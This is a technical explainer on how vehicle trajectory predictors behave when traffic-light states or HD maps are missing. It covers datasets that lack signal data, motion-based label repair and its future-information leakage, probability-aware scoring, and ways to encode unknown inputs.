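# How vehicle trajectory predictors behave when traffic-signal or map information is missing

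## What a trajectory predictor does and which inputs it can lose

A trajectory predictor forecasts the future positions of road users from their recent motion and the scene around them. Self-driving vehicles need these forecasts to plan a path that avoids where other traffic will be in a few seconds, which at a junction often depends on a traffic light. For example, suppose a car is approaching a junction at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and is 30 metres from the stop line. A self-driving vehicle is waiting on the side road, and its cameras have no view of the light facing the car. If that light is green and the car holds its speed, it will be 20 metres past the line in five seconds. If the light is red and the car brakes evenly to stop at the line, it will still be moving slowly through the last metre before the line. The car's motion so far may be the same in both cases.

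The two futures are less than a metre apart after one second and about 21 metres apart after five. *Interaction-Based Trajectory Prediction Over a Hybrid Traffic Graph* (Kumar, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern for traffic in general. Over one to three seconds, a vehicle's current motion largely determines where it goes, while over six to ten seconds its destination, the other road users and the signals matter more. A missing traffic-light input should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly at the start of a forecast but substantially towards the end.

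### From perception to planning

In many driving systems, prediction is the middle stage of three. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. The predictor extends each object's path into the future, and a planning algorithm then plans the vehicle's own motion. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses the forecasts to rule out paths that could end in a collision and to choose a safe one. On the side road, a planner that receives only the braking forecast may pull out in front of a car that has a green light. If it receives only the driving-on forecast, it will wait for a car that has already stopped.

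In a modular driving system, the predictor works from what Mu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *MoST*, call symbolic perception outputs, such as boxes around vehicles, a graph of the road and the states of the lights, rather than from camera images. These outputs are compact and easy to rearrange for simulated tests, but any perception error passes straight into the forecast. The alternative is to train one network end to end on raw sensor data, which takes far more computing and leaves engineers with less to inspect. Abdel Madjid and colleagues classify Tesla's approach as end-to-end and that of Waymo, the robotaxi company, as modular. An end-to-end network may have no separate signal-state input that could go missing, so most of what follows concerns modular systems.

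A trajectory predictor receives a short track of past positions, usually with speed and heading, for the target vehicle, whose path it forecasts, and for each nearby road user. Waymo runs a public forecasting contest on its own recordings, and the rules in Waymo's *Motion Prediction* allow one second of past tracks and require a forecast of the next eight seconds. Tracks can also have gaps, for instance when a bus passes in front of a cyclist, and Waymo's data flag every time step without a measurement.

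A high-definition (HD) map gives lane geometry, lane connections, crosswalks and stop lines to within centimetres. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Waymo's dataset, lists lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps, all as curves with a point every half metre. Such a map narrows the forecast to places where a car could plausibly go. But the map has to exist for that road and be up to date, and the vehicle has to know its own position precisely enough to align the map with its sensor data.

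The signal state given to the predictor is the colour a traffic light shows to a given lane at a given moment. The format described in Waymo's *Motion* stores the light states at each time step, together with the identifiers of the lanes they control. The signal input therefore depends on the map, since a red light is of little use to a model that has no lane to attach it to. Even a perfect reading covers only the past and the present, and the light may change during the forecast. In *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019), roadside equipment sends the vehicle the light's future states by radio. Where that equipment exists, it could also supply the light's colour when the cameras cannot detect it.

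### Two ways of feeding the scene to a network

A raster model turns the scene into an image. *MotionCNN* (Konev, Brodt and Sanakoyeu, 2022) draws a bird's-eye view of 224 by 224 pixels, rotated so that the target vehicle always sits at the same pixel and moves in the same direction. The image has 25 layers, compared with three in an ordinary photograph. Three of the 25 hold a coloured map with road lines, crosswalks and traffic lights. Eleven show the target vehicle's position at eleven moments over the past second, and the other eleven show the other road users at the same moments. A convolutional neural network, a type of model developed for image recognition, predicts the target vehicle's future coordinates from all the layers.

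Predictors that take the scene as an image receive a signal state as a patch of colour. The raster model in *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (2019), for example, uses a coloured circle where a lane meets a signalised junction. If the state is missing and the designer has not reserved a colour for "unknown", the software may draw no circle, and the network then receives much the same pixels as it would at a junction without lights.

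Attention-based models take the scene as a set of separate items, each a short list of numbers, rather than as a picture. For each item, attention computes how much weight to give every other item. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) uses four groups of items: the target vehicle's history, the road users closest to it, the closest road segments as short straight lines, and the closest traffic lights, each with a state, a position and a confidence value. Items in different groups have different numbers of features, so a small layer first converts every item $x$ to a common length by computing $\mathrm{relu}(Wx+b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and relu replaces negative numbers with zero.

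The designer then chooses between early and late fusion. In early fusion, one attention network processes all the items together, so a red light can affect the weight given to a braking car from the first layer on. In late fusion, each group has its own network, and only the decoder, which produces the trajectories, combines the results. Either design can represent a lost light by omitting its item or giving it low confidence, which marks the gap more clearly than a patch of bare road in a raster image. How well the network handles the gap still depends on whether its training data contained similar gaps. Mu and colleagues report that the field has moved away from rasters because drawing the scene as an image loses detail.

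Both kinds of model output several alternative futures, called modes, each with a probability. MotionCNN produces six trajectories whose probabilities add up to 1. Wayformer also predicts a spread around each position, and for the contest it generates 64 modes per network and merges them into six. Its training rule helps keep the modes distinct. For each recorded example, the rule moves only the closest mode towards the recorded trajectory and raises that mode's probability. When the recorded car drives through, a mode in which the car stops becomes less probable, but its trajectory stays the same.

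### Scoring a forecast

The commonest accuracy measure is minADE, the average distance between the true path and the closest of the predicted paths, in metres. With $K$ predicted paths over $T$ time steps,

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t - \hat{s}^{\,k}_t \right\rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the true position at step $t$ and $\hat{s}^{\,k}_t$ is the position in path $k$. The final displacement error keeps only the last step, $\lVert s_T - \hat{s}^{\,k}_T\rVert$, and minFDE is its smallest value over the $K$ paths. Suppose the predictor on the side road offers only the braking future and the car drives on. With two samples a second, as in Waymo's contest, the average error over five seconds is about 8 metres and the final error about 21.

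*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) defines miss rate as the share of cases in which the error at the endpoint exceeds a threshold. Argoverse, another public collection of driving recordings, uses a fixed threshold of 2 metres. Waymo counts a miss when none of the predicted paths falls within limits that grow with time: 2 metres along the direction of travel and 1 metre across it at three seconds, 3.6 and 1.8 at five, and 6 and 3 at eight. These limits shrink for slow vehicles, down to half. Miss rates from the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

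minADE ignores the probabilities that a predictor assigns to its forecasts, so it can stay low even when a missing traffic signal makes those probabilities, which the planner needs most, badly wrong. Suppose a predictor forecasts both futures for a car, with 95% on braking and 5% on driving on. If the car drives on, minADE is nearly perfect, but a planner that relied on the 95% would have pulled out. minFDE and miss rate have the same weakness. Ettinger and colleagues proposed mean average precision (mAP) as a remedy. It ranks predictions by confidence, penalizes confident misses, and averages over eight path shapes, including left turns, U-turns and standing still, so that the many cars going straight do not dominate the score.

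### When the input is lost

An input is missing at test time if the model had it during training but does not have it in use. This happens when a lorry blocks the camera's view of a light, or when a vehicle leaves the area that its maps cover. The network has learned to rely on the input and may not have been trained to work without it. Hagenus and colleagues discuss the wider problem as distributional shift, in which the data a model receives on the road differ from its training data and its accuracy can fall substantially.

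A predictor can also learn without the input from the start. nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, records where the traffic lights are but omits their colours, so Kumar and colleagues had to label every light in it "unknown". A model trained on this data never learns to rely on the signal state. It learns how vehicles behave at lights in general, across all colours, but it cannot use a signal state when one is available.

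Finally, the input may be present but wrong, as when a map is out of date. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, show a left-turn light labelled red while several vehicles pull away from a standstill and cross the line. They attribute such errors to the software that interprets the camera images. Wrong inputs may well be worse than blank ones, because a blank can at least serve as a warning.

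These categories overlap in real data. Yan and colleagues distinguish lights with a recorded location but no recorded state from lights with no record at all, and together the two make up 71.7% of the signal states in the Waymo data. Training on those recordings therefore includes many unlabelled lights even before an experimenter removes any on purpose, so describing the signal as "missing at test time" overstates how new the situation is to the predictor.

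### Hidden, dark and overridden signals

The categories so far describe the data but not what is happening at the junction. Inputs with the same information missing can come from quite different traffic situations.

A hidden signal is a working traffic light that the vehicle cannot see or read. Kumar and colleagues name occlusion, glare and poor visibility as causes. A more ordinary cause, noted by Yan and colleagues, is that the cameras capture only the lights for the vehicle's own approach. Drivers who face the hidden light still stop on red and go on green. The controller does not give green to conflicting movements at the same time, so the hidden colour also limits what everyone else at the junction can do. The movement of surrounding traffic therefore gives some evidence of the light's state.

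The US highway agency, FHWA, defines a signal's dark mode as "the lack of all signal indications at a signalized location" and associates it chiefly with power failures. A dark signal has no colour to find out, and a different rule applies. New York law, as given in the New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signals; malfunction* (2014), requires drivers to stop as they would at a stop sign. California's rule, quoted in the City of Fullerton's *Safety Tips*, is to stop and then proceed with caution when it is safe. In a letter to a city traffic engineer, FHWA describes the result as an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction must stop before entering.

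The right forecast depends on whether the signal is hidden or dark. If it is hidden, the approaching car will most likely either drive through or stop and wait, so a predictor that offers both forecasts covers the main possibilities. If it is dark, a law-abiding driver stops, then sets off again within seconds, when a gap comes. Drivers do not normally do this at a red or green light, so a forecast divided between those two cases can miss it entirely. Some drivers will not stop at a dark signal because they do not notice it or they ignore the rule.

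A traffic light is overridden when directions from a police officer or other person replace its indication. Under the New York statute, an officer's direction to proceed cancels the duty to stop at a broken light. Officers also direct traffic at junctions where the lights still work, and there the camera may correctly report red while the officer waves the lane through. The predictor then receives a correct reading of the light that misleads it about the traffic, and no sensor check would reveal a fault.

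Predictors seldom have a way to represent these differences. The model by Kumar and colleagues has six categories for signs and lights: stop sign, yield sign, red, green, yellow and unknown. A dark signal would have to be labelled "unknown", as hidden signals are, and the part of the model that estimates the state of unknown lights can choose only red, green or yellow, all of which are wrong for a dark signal. A clear camera image of an unlit lamp contains the evidence needed to tell a dark signal from a hidden one, but that evidence is lost when perception reduces the image to a single label.

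A missing map resembles a hidden light, because kerbs and painted lines still channel the traffic. Roadworks are closer to an override, because the stored map still contains the old lanes while cones direct traffic elsewhere. Maps have no close equivalent of a dark signal.

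## Why signal data are missing from driving datasets, and how they are filled in

Of seven public datasets that researchers use to train and test predictors, only two contain traffic-light colours read by a vehicle's cameras. A third, nuPlan, which is designed for testing planners, contains colours that its makers later inferred from how the traffic moved. The other four contain no traffic-light colours, so a predictor trained on any of them has never received that input.

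### Which datasets record the lights

The two datasets with camera readings are Waymo's and one from Lyft, the ride-hailing company. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the Lyft data, which cover 1,118 hours of driving by 20 cars on a single 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto, California, and include traffic-light states.

Camera readings also have gaps. In *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment*, Monninger, Weber and Staab (2023) found that the traffic-light states in the Lyft dataset are noisy because other objects block the view. One of their tests needed a light's colour at the moment the recording car entered the junction, and only 13,000 of 109,000 scenes were usable. They attribute this to the position of the cameras, which puts some lights out of view in the last metre. A correct colour can also be assigned to the wrong lane. Monninger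 and colleagues found 20 errors in how Lyft's hand-made map links lights to lanes, including a left-turn lane assigned to the light for traffic going straight.

Datasets without traffic-light colours lack them mostly because their makers chose not to record them. The map in *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) contains lane segments, drivable areas, pedestrian crossings and, in one part of the dataset, ground height, but no traffic lights. The forecasting part also has no camera images from which users could read the lights, even though its scenarios were selected to favour paths through junctions, where the lights matter most. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which presents the nuPlan dataset, lists the older Argoverse 1 as having no traffic-light data either.

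For the INTERACTION dataset, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019, *INTERACTION Dataset*) used drones and fixed traffic cameras to record drivers negotiating with one another, which they considered rare at signals. Only one of their locations has traffic lights. It accounts for 60 of about 991 recorded minutes, and the paper describes no record of which colour the lights showed.

| Dataset | Hours | Signal states | Source |
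|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | Camera readings | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Lyft Level 5 | 1,118 | Camera readings | Houston and colleagues |
| nuPlan | 1,282 | Inferred from motion | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2 | 763 | None | Wilson and colleagues |
| Argoverse 1 | 320 | None | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| INTERACTION | 16.5 | None described | Zhan and colleagues |
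| nuScenes | 5.5 | Locations only | Kumar and colleagues |

A score on Argoverse therefore measures how well a model forecasts without signal data, which no model in the ranking has. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of past motion, compared with one second in Waymo's contest, so a predictor has a better chance of detecting that a car is already braking.

### Filling the gaps in the Waymo data

Yan and colleagues built an automatic method to repair the signal states in Waymo's training and validation data, which contain over 530,000 nine-second scenarios. More than 360,000 of these (about 68%) include a junction with traffic lights. Signal states were missing or unknown for 71.7% of the lane samples at these junctions, counting every lane ten times a second. A car that recorded only the lights for its own approach to a four-way junction would leave about 75% blank, so the cameras' limited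 view could explain most of the gap. The blanks therefore fall mainly on lights that face other approaches, like the light facing the car on the main road in the earlier example, rather than at random.

The true share is probably higher, because the method counts a junction as signalised only if the data include a signal record for at least one of its lanes. It therefore misses junctions that have lights but no records.

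Waymo's map does not mark junctions, so the method identifies them by grouping lanes that fan out from one point or converge on one. It then sorts the lanes into movements, such as the left turn from the south. A typical four-way junction has eight movements. Right turns are not counted separately because they usually run at the same time as the traffic going straight.

The method next estimates a colour for each movement from the vehicles in it. It ignores vehicles turning right, since many US junctions allow that on red. The average acceleration of vehicle $k$ around time $t$ is

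$$\bar{a}_k(t)=\frac{\sum_{\tau=t-\Delta t}^{t+\Delta t} f_k(\tau)\,a_k(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau=t-\Delta t}^{t+\Delta t} f_k(\tau)}$$

where $a_k(\tau)$ is the vehicle's acceleration at time $\tau$ and $\Delta t$ is one second. The weight $f_k(\tau)$ depends on the vehicle's acceleration and its distance from the stop line, and vehicles more than 30 metres away get no weight. The window runs one second into the future as well as one second into the past.

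The method combines these averages across all vehicles in the movement and does the same for speed. A speed above 3.5 m/s or an acceleration above 0.5 m/s² indicates green. A speed below 0.5 m/s or braking harder than 2 m/s² indicates red. For values in between, the method gives no estimate. It also sums the weights to produce a confidence score.

The method then compares its estimate with the camera's record. It uses the estimate to fill in blanks, and to overwrite the record where the two disagree and the confidence score is at least 1. A single car crossing the stop line at speed can be enough to reach that score.

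The result may still contain blanks, or impossible combinations such as green for two streams that cross. Most US signals follow the standard ring-and-barrier scheme, which lets only certain movements have green at the same time. The method allows ten patterns for a four-way junction and picks the one that best fits the confident estimates. If patterns tie, it keeps the one from the moment before. Suppose the only moving vehicle is a car crossing the junction on the main road at 10 metres per second. Its speed suggests that its own movement has green, and every allowed pattern with that green has red for the side road. Those patterns differ for oncoming traffic and left turns, so the colours for those movements are closer to guesses.

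Finally, the method removes any red or green that lasts three seconds or less between two periods of the other colour, and it marks the last two seconds before each red as yellow.

### How accurate the repaired states are

Nobody knows the true colours of the missing Waymo lights, so Yan and colleagues first tested the method in a traffic simulator. They modelled one junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for an hour under each of three signal timings. In each nine-second stretch they picked a random vehicle to stand in for the recording car, hid the lights on other approaches with a probability of 80%, and corrupted 5% of the visible readings. The method got 96.1% to 97.7% of the states right, counting visible lights as well as hidden ones. They chose the thresholds by trying 960 combinations in the same simulation, so accuracy on real roads is likely to be lower.

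In the real data, 15.7% of the scenarios with signals originally had at least one vehicle apparently crossing on red, which is implausibly high. After the repair, the figure was 2.9%. This is good evidence that many of the original readings were wrong, but weaker evidence that the new ones are right. The method assigns green largely because vehicles are crossing, so it would reduce apparent violations even where it assigned the wrong colour.

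The method probably also erases some real violations. A lone driver who runs a red light at speed moves just like a driver with a green light, so the method may change a correct camera reading from red to green. A predictor trained on the repaired data would then learn that drivers obey lights more reliably than they do.

Yan and colleagues did not repair Waymo's test data because each scenario contains only one second of motion, which is too little for the method. A predictor trained on the repaired data and entered in Waymo's contest would therefore learn from nearly complete signals but be scored on data that still have the original gaps.

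The method also does not generate flashing signals, and its developers expect it to do worse at junctions with five or more approaches or an unusual layout. All ten patterns for a four-way junction give green to at least two movements, so none of them fits a dark signal. Monninger and colleagues describe Lyft scenes where every light for straight-ahead traffic is recorded as red while vehicles in all lanes drive through. They mention flashing red lights and police control as examples of such situations. Ring-and-barrier patterns would turn such a scene into ordinary reds and greens, removing the only sign that something unusual was happening.

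### nuPlan's inferred lights

Karnchanachari and colleagues labelled the lights in nuPlan from motion alone. Their map has lane connectors, each of which is a path through the junction from one lane to another, and every connector gets its own signal state. A connector is green if vehicles are moving along it. To test this, the software measures how far a vehicle's path strays from the connector, using the directed Hausdorff distance:

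$$h(A,B)=\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{b\in B}\ \lVert a-b\rVert$$

Here $A$ is the vehicle's path and $B$ the connector. For each point on the path, the formula finds the nearest point on the connector, and $h$ is the largest of these distances. A small value means the vehicle followed the connector all the way.

A connector is labeled red if the vehicles in the lane leading to it are stopped or slowing down near the junction. If the lane and the connector are both empty, the state stays "unknown", whereas the Waymo repair fills in every missing state. Yellow counts as green because vehicles may still move on yellow.

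The software then gives parallel connectors the same state, so that empty lanes also have one. It also moves each colour change earlier by a fixed time, because drivers need a moment to react to a new green and some are still crossing when the light turns red.

The authors checked the result against about 1,000 frames that they had labelled by hand, and compared it with YOLOv3, an image-recognition network trained on a separate collection of traffic-light pictures. The motion rule recovered 5.2 times as many states as YOLOv3, which missed lights that were far away or very close. Accuracy was similar, at 68.7% for the motion rule and 66.4% for YOLOv3 on the lights it could detect. The gain is therefore almost entirely in coverage, and YOLOv3 was a weak baseline because nobody had adapted it to nuPlan's cameras.

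An accuracy of 68.7% means that nearly a third of the checked labels were wrong. This is well below the 96% or more in the Waymo study, but it was measured at real junctions against hand-checked colours, on frames deliberately chosen to include light changes. Karnchanachari and colleagues say their method works less well around these changes because drivers respond with a lag. A fixed correction cannot fit both quick and slow drivers. The right colour also matters most for prediction at these moments, since a car's past motion does not yet show how its driver will respond.

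### Labels that give away the future

Both methods use future motion. The Waymo method averages over the second after each moment, and it needs data from further ahead to remove short phases and place the yellows. The nuPlan rule uses each vehicle's past and future path. This is sensible for replaying recorded traffic in a simulator, because the lights should fit what the vehicles do. It is a problem for training a predictor, because the labels contain information about the same motion the predictor has to forecast.

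A real traffic light influences the driver, who may or may not obey it. With an inferred label the influence runs the other way, from the car's movement to the colour. Let $X$ be the target vehicle's past track, $Y$ its future track, $S$ the true colour and $L$ the inferred label. If $L$ were just an imperfect reading of $S$, it would add nothing for anyone who already knew $S$:

$$P(Y\mid X,S,L)=P(Y\mid X,S)$$

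Label leakage occurs when this equation fails because the label carries information about the car's future that the real light does not.

Suppose a driver waits alone at a red light and, distracted by a phone, sets off four seconds after it turns green. During those four seconds, a forecast should allow for both a prompt start and a late one. If no other traffic reveals the change, the Waymo method has only a stationary car to go on and keeps the label red until about a second before the car moves. A predictor trained on such labels can learn that a new green means the car is about to go, with no allowance for slow drivers. Red-light runners also leak future motion into the labels, since the method marks the light green only because they are about to cross.

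nuPlan's labels can also reveal a route. Say a car is approaching in a lane from which it may turn left or go straight. If it later turns left, its path marks the left-turn connector green, and the correction for reaction time extends that green back to before the turn. The connector for going straight may stay unknown. A predictor that compares the two could read off the turn before the car begins it.

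The leak should be worst in light traffic, where one driver's choice may decide the colour assigned to a signal. In heavier traffic, the label draws on many vehicles. One second of hindsight can be enough to reveal whether a car goes or waits, and that choice can shift its position by many metres at the end of an eight-second forecast.

Neither group appears to have dealt with this leakage. Yan and colleagues offer their data for trajectory prediction, among other uses, but do not discuss leakage. Karnchanachari and colleagues present the use of future tracks as an advantage of labelling after the event. They keep recordings from the same city and day from appearing in both the training and the test data, but this prevents a different kind of leakage. No one seems to have measured how much leakage from future tracks affects predictors.

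Labels inferred from motion do not always reveal much about individual vehicles. Monninger and colleagues used vehicle motion to work out which light controls which lane. They first assumed that every light controls every lane at the junction, then dropped a link if significantly more than 5% of the vehicles in the lane crossed while that light was red. This kept 98.3% of the true links, and 78.3% of the links it kept were correct. The links are lasting facts about the junction, inferred from about 124,000 vehicles, so they reveal almost nothing about any one vehicle.

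A signal's state can change from second to second, so fewer vehicles can be used to infer it. One remedy would be to recompute the label for each target vehicle without using that vehicle's own track. A stricter remedy would use only past observations, as a vehicle must when it estimates a light while driving. Training the same predictor on both kinds of label and testing it against real signal readings would show how much leaked future information affects the results. A predictor trained and scored on inferred lights may look more accurate than it would be on the road, where future observations are unavailable.

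## What a forecast should look like when the signal is unknown

A predictor that does not know a light's colour should forecast the futures that each colour would lead to, and give each future the probability of its colour. Let $X$ now stand for everything the predictor does receive, including the map and the tracks of all visible road users. Let $s$ be the missing signal state and $Y$ the target vehicle's future. Then

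$$p(Y\mid X)=\sum_{s} p(Y\mid X,s)\,p(s\mid X)$$

Statisticians call this marginalising over $s$. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, give the same formula for missing inputs of any kind.

The factor $p(Y\mid X,s)$ is the predictor's forecast when the signal colour is given. It may still contain several futures, since a few drivers run red lights and a queue can hold a car back on green. The other factor, $p(s\mid X)$, is the probability of each colour given the visible traffic. If cars are streaming out of the side road, the main road almost certainly has a red light, and the forecast should be nearly the same as if the camera had detected the colour.

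### A car 40 metres from the line

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and is 40 metres from the stop line. On green it holds its speed, and after five seconds it is 60 metres further on. On red it brakes evenly at 1.8 m/s², which brings it to rest exactly at the line. After five seconds it has covered

$$12\times 5-\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.8\times 5^2=37.5\ \text{metres}$$

The braking starts only now, so the car's past track is the same for both signal colours. If nothing else in the scene indicates the colour and the two are equally likely, the correct forecast assigns 50% probability to each future.

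A network that outputs a single path cannot represent both futures. Their even average is 48.75 metres, which is inside the junction, 8.75 metres past the line, where the car is in neither future. Training on squared error favours this average over either future. The average is always 11.25 metres off, for a squared error of about 127, while picking one future is exactly right half the time and 22.5 metres off the other half, for a mean squared error of about 253.

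Training on plain distance has a different fault. When the two signal colours are equally likely, every point between their two futures has the same expected error. If one colour is even slightly more likely, the best single answer is that colour's future, so the forecast leaves out the other future even if its probability is 45%.

The network built by Kumar and colleagues outputs one path per vehicle, but it can produce each term of the formula. When they changed a light from red to green by hand, the network predicted that the waiting cars would start moving. Running such a network once for each colour and weighting the results by the probability of each colour would give the full forecast.

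The weights should change as the car approaches. If it is still doing 12 m/s with 20 metres to go, stopping would require braking at 3.6 m/s², twice the earlier rate. Most drivers facing a red light would have slowed by then, so green becomes more likely even without a camera reading of the light.

The sum also has to include dark signals. For about 6.7 seconds, until the car reaches the line, a driver braking for a dark signal moves just like one braking for a red light. After that, the driver at the dark signal sets off at the next gap in traffic, while the driver at the red light waits.

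### Scoring the probabilities

Because minADE ignores probabilities, a predictor with one mode for each possible future will score near zero in this example, regardless of the probabilities it assigns. Most of a missing signal's effect on a forecast may therefore not show up in the score.

Adding modes makes this worse. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that with enough samples a model can reach deceptively low minADE values. Training a model to minimise minADE also distorts its probabilities. According to *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024), a model that learns a distribution this way ends up with the square root of the true probability density. If driving on is four times as likely as stopping, the model would rate it only about twice as likely.

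The negative log-likelihood does measure the probabilities. In the two-future case it is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and lower is better. The 50/50 forecast scores 0.69 every time. A forecast with 95% on braking scores 0.05 when the car brakes and 3.00 when it drives on, an average of 1.52. On average, no forecast can beat one that states the true probabilities.

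*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists several other metrics that take confidence into account. One is Brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-q)^2$ to the final error of the closest predicted path, where $q$ is the probability the model assigned to that path. Nayakanti and colleagues report that Argoverse uses it for its ranking. They train the mode probabilities of their own model, Wayformer, with a log-likelihood term, so training penalises wrong probabilities even when minADE does not.

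Scores for single vehicles still miss one error. Suppose two cars approach the junction on crossing roads, both lights are hidden, and each car has a 50% chance of driving on. Treating the cars as independent gives a 25% chance that both enter the junction together. The true chance is close to zero, because the controller never gives both roads green. The correct joint forecast keeps the sum over signal states on the outside:

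$$p(Y_1,Y_2\mid X)=\sum_s p(s\mid X)\,p(Y_1\mid X,s)\,p(Y_2\mid X,s)$$

Here $s$ covers the lights for both roads, and the formula assumes that the drivers do not otherwise react to each other. Nayakanti and colleagues list independent forecasts for each road user as a limitation of Wayformer. When the lights are visible, each forecast already reflects its own light, so treating the forecasts as independent causes less error. When the lights are hidden, a planner that multiplies the separate forecasts will assign probability to conflicts that the signals rule out.

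### Three networks without a signal

How close a network comes to the right forecast depends on whether its training included examples with the signal state missing. Suppose the signal state $s$ was always given in training as red, yellow or green. Training adjusted the network's output $f(X,s)$ to reduce the average loss $\ell(Y,f(X,s))$, but that average never included the output for a missing signal, $f(X,\text{blank})$. Two such networks could agree on every training example and give opposite forecasts when the signal is missing. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) classifies gaps in the data that did not occur in training as a distributional shift, which ordinary training does not address.

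For a network trained without signal data, a junction with a hidden light is an ordinary input. With enough data and a loss that rewards correct probabilities, its forecast $g(X)$ approaches $p(Y\mid X)$, even though the network never explicitly estimates the light's colour. However, the network cannot use the colour even when the light is visible.

Random blanking during training, or input dropout, aims for both abilities in one network. If developers blank the light in a share $r$ of the examples, the training loss becomes

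$$L=(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,f(X,s))\big]+r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,f(X,\text{blank}))\big]$$

The left-hand term trains the network to forecast when the colour is known, and the right-hand term trains it to forecast when the colour is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible network then learns both, provided that the code for a blank is not a value the input can really take and that the choice of which examples to blank does not depend on the scene or the outcome. The second condition is needed because, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, a choice that depends on the inputs can reveal the hidden ones. If developers blanked only red lights, for example, the network would learn that a blank means red.

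Filling in a typical value for a missing input can give the wrong prediction, as Josse and colleagues show with a small example. An input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is its square plus some noise. When the input is missing, the best prediction is the average of the squares, $1/3$. Filling in the average input, $1/2$, gives $1/4$. For a traffic light, the equivalent is to fill in the most likely colour, which produces a forecast for that colour and omits what would happen under the other.

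Josse and colleagues prove that it does work to fill in each plausible value in turn and average the predictions, weighted by how likely each value is given the other inputs. This is the marginalisation formula again, and it needs no retraining. The proof covers a single predicted number, but the same steps apply to the probabilities of whole paths. Nguyen and colleagues consider the method practical only when the missing input is small. One light needs three runs of the network, one for each colour. Eight movements with three colours each need 6,561 runs, or ten if yellow is ignored and the signals are limited to the ten patterns that Yan and colleagues allow at a four-way junction. A missing map has no such short list of possibilities. The weights, $p(s\mid X)$, also have to be estimated separately, because the deprived network does not supply them.

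### How to encode a missing light

A neural network needs a number in every input slot, so developers have to choose how to represent an unknown traffic signal. The most common choice is zero, which often already has another meaning.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a Waymo research model that plans the vehicle's own path from a bird's-eye image. The image shows each lane in a shade of grey that depends on its traffic light, with the brightest grey for red, a middle grey for yellow and a darker grey for "green or unknown". The network therefore cannot tell a green light from one that the cameras failed to read.

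Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, work out what a network learns from such a code. For any input that carries the shared value, the best it can do is a blend of the two cases. The weight on "missing" is

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta}{\eta+p_\mu}$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the value is missing and $p_\mu$ the probability that it is present and equal to the filler. Suppose a developer used one code for green and unknown on the Waymo data, where 71.7% of the states are missing or unknown, and a third of the recorded lights were green. Then $\eta$ is 0.717, $p_\mu$ is about 0.094 and $\alpha$ is 88%. If every driver goes on green and half go when the light is unknown, the network would learn that the shared code means a 56% chance of going. A green light that the camera had read perfectly would hardly change the forecast.

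For inputs with a few fixed values, Bertsimas and colleagues recommend treating "missing" as a separate category. On 41 datasets, they compared this with filling in the most common value. Filling in clearly reduced accuracy when they generated the outcomes artificially, but they found no significant difference with real outcomes. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a very flexible model, so it shows which way of encoding missing values is safe but not how much a bad one reduces accuracy in practice.

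Filling in missing inputs with zeros causes a different problem in attention-based models. Wayformer's first layer, $\mathrm{relu}(Wx+b)$, turns an all-zero item into $\mathrm{relu}(b)$, which is generally not zero, so the empty item still takes part in the attention calculation. Wayformer also measures positions from the target vehicle, so a light with all-zero coordinates would be placed exactly at the vehicle's position.

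Leaving the item out avoids this, and there is some evidence from image recognition that it disrupts predictions less. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues removed small squares from photographs, blacking them out for a convolutional network and dropping the corresponding items for an attention-based one. The convolutional network began to give labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the photograph. With a quarter of the image gone, its labels were largely irrelevant. The attention-based network mostly kept its original label or gave a related one. Retraining with half the squares removed at random made the convolutional network much more stable.

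An attention-based design does not help if the developer still fills in missing inputs with zeros. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out parts of brain scans and found that an attention-based network's answers shifted systematically towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible. A trajectory predictor given zeros for a missing signal could similarly lean towards "go" or "stop".

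These results apply only partly to traffic lights. Stability is a good sign when a corner of a photograph is removed, because the correct answer usually stays the same. But when a traffic light is removed from the input, the forecast should change from mostly one future to two, so a predictor that remains confident in one future may be wrong even though its output is stable.

An omitted item is also ambiguous, because a junction without lights has no item either. An explicit "unknown" category records that a light exists. Kumar and colleagues use one, and for past positions they add a flag that is 1 for a measured value and 0 for padding. Waymo's *tf.Example Format* has a similar flag for every map point. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) sets missing inputs to zero and appends a list showing which inputs are real, so the network can distinguish a real zero from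 a missing value.

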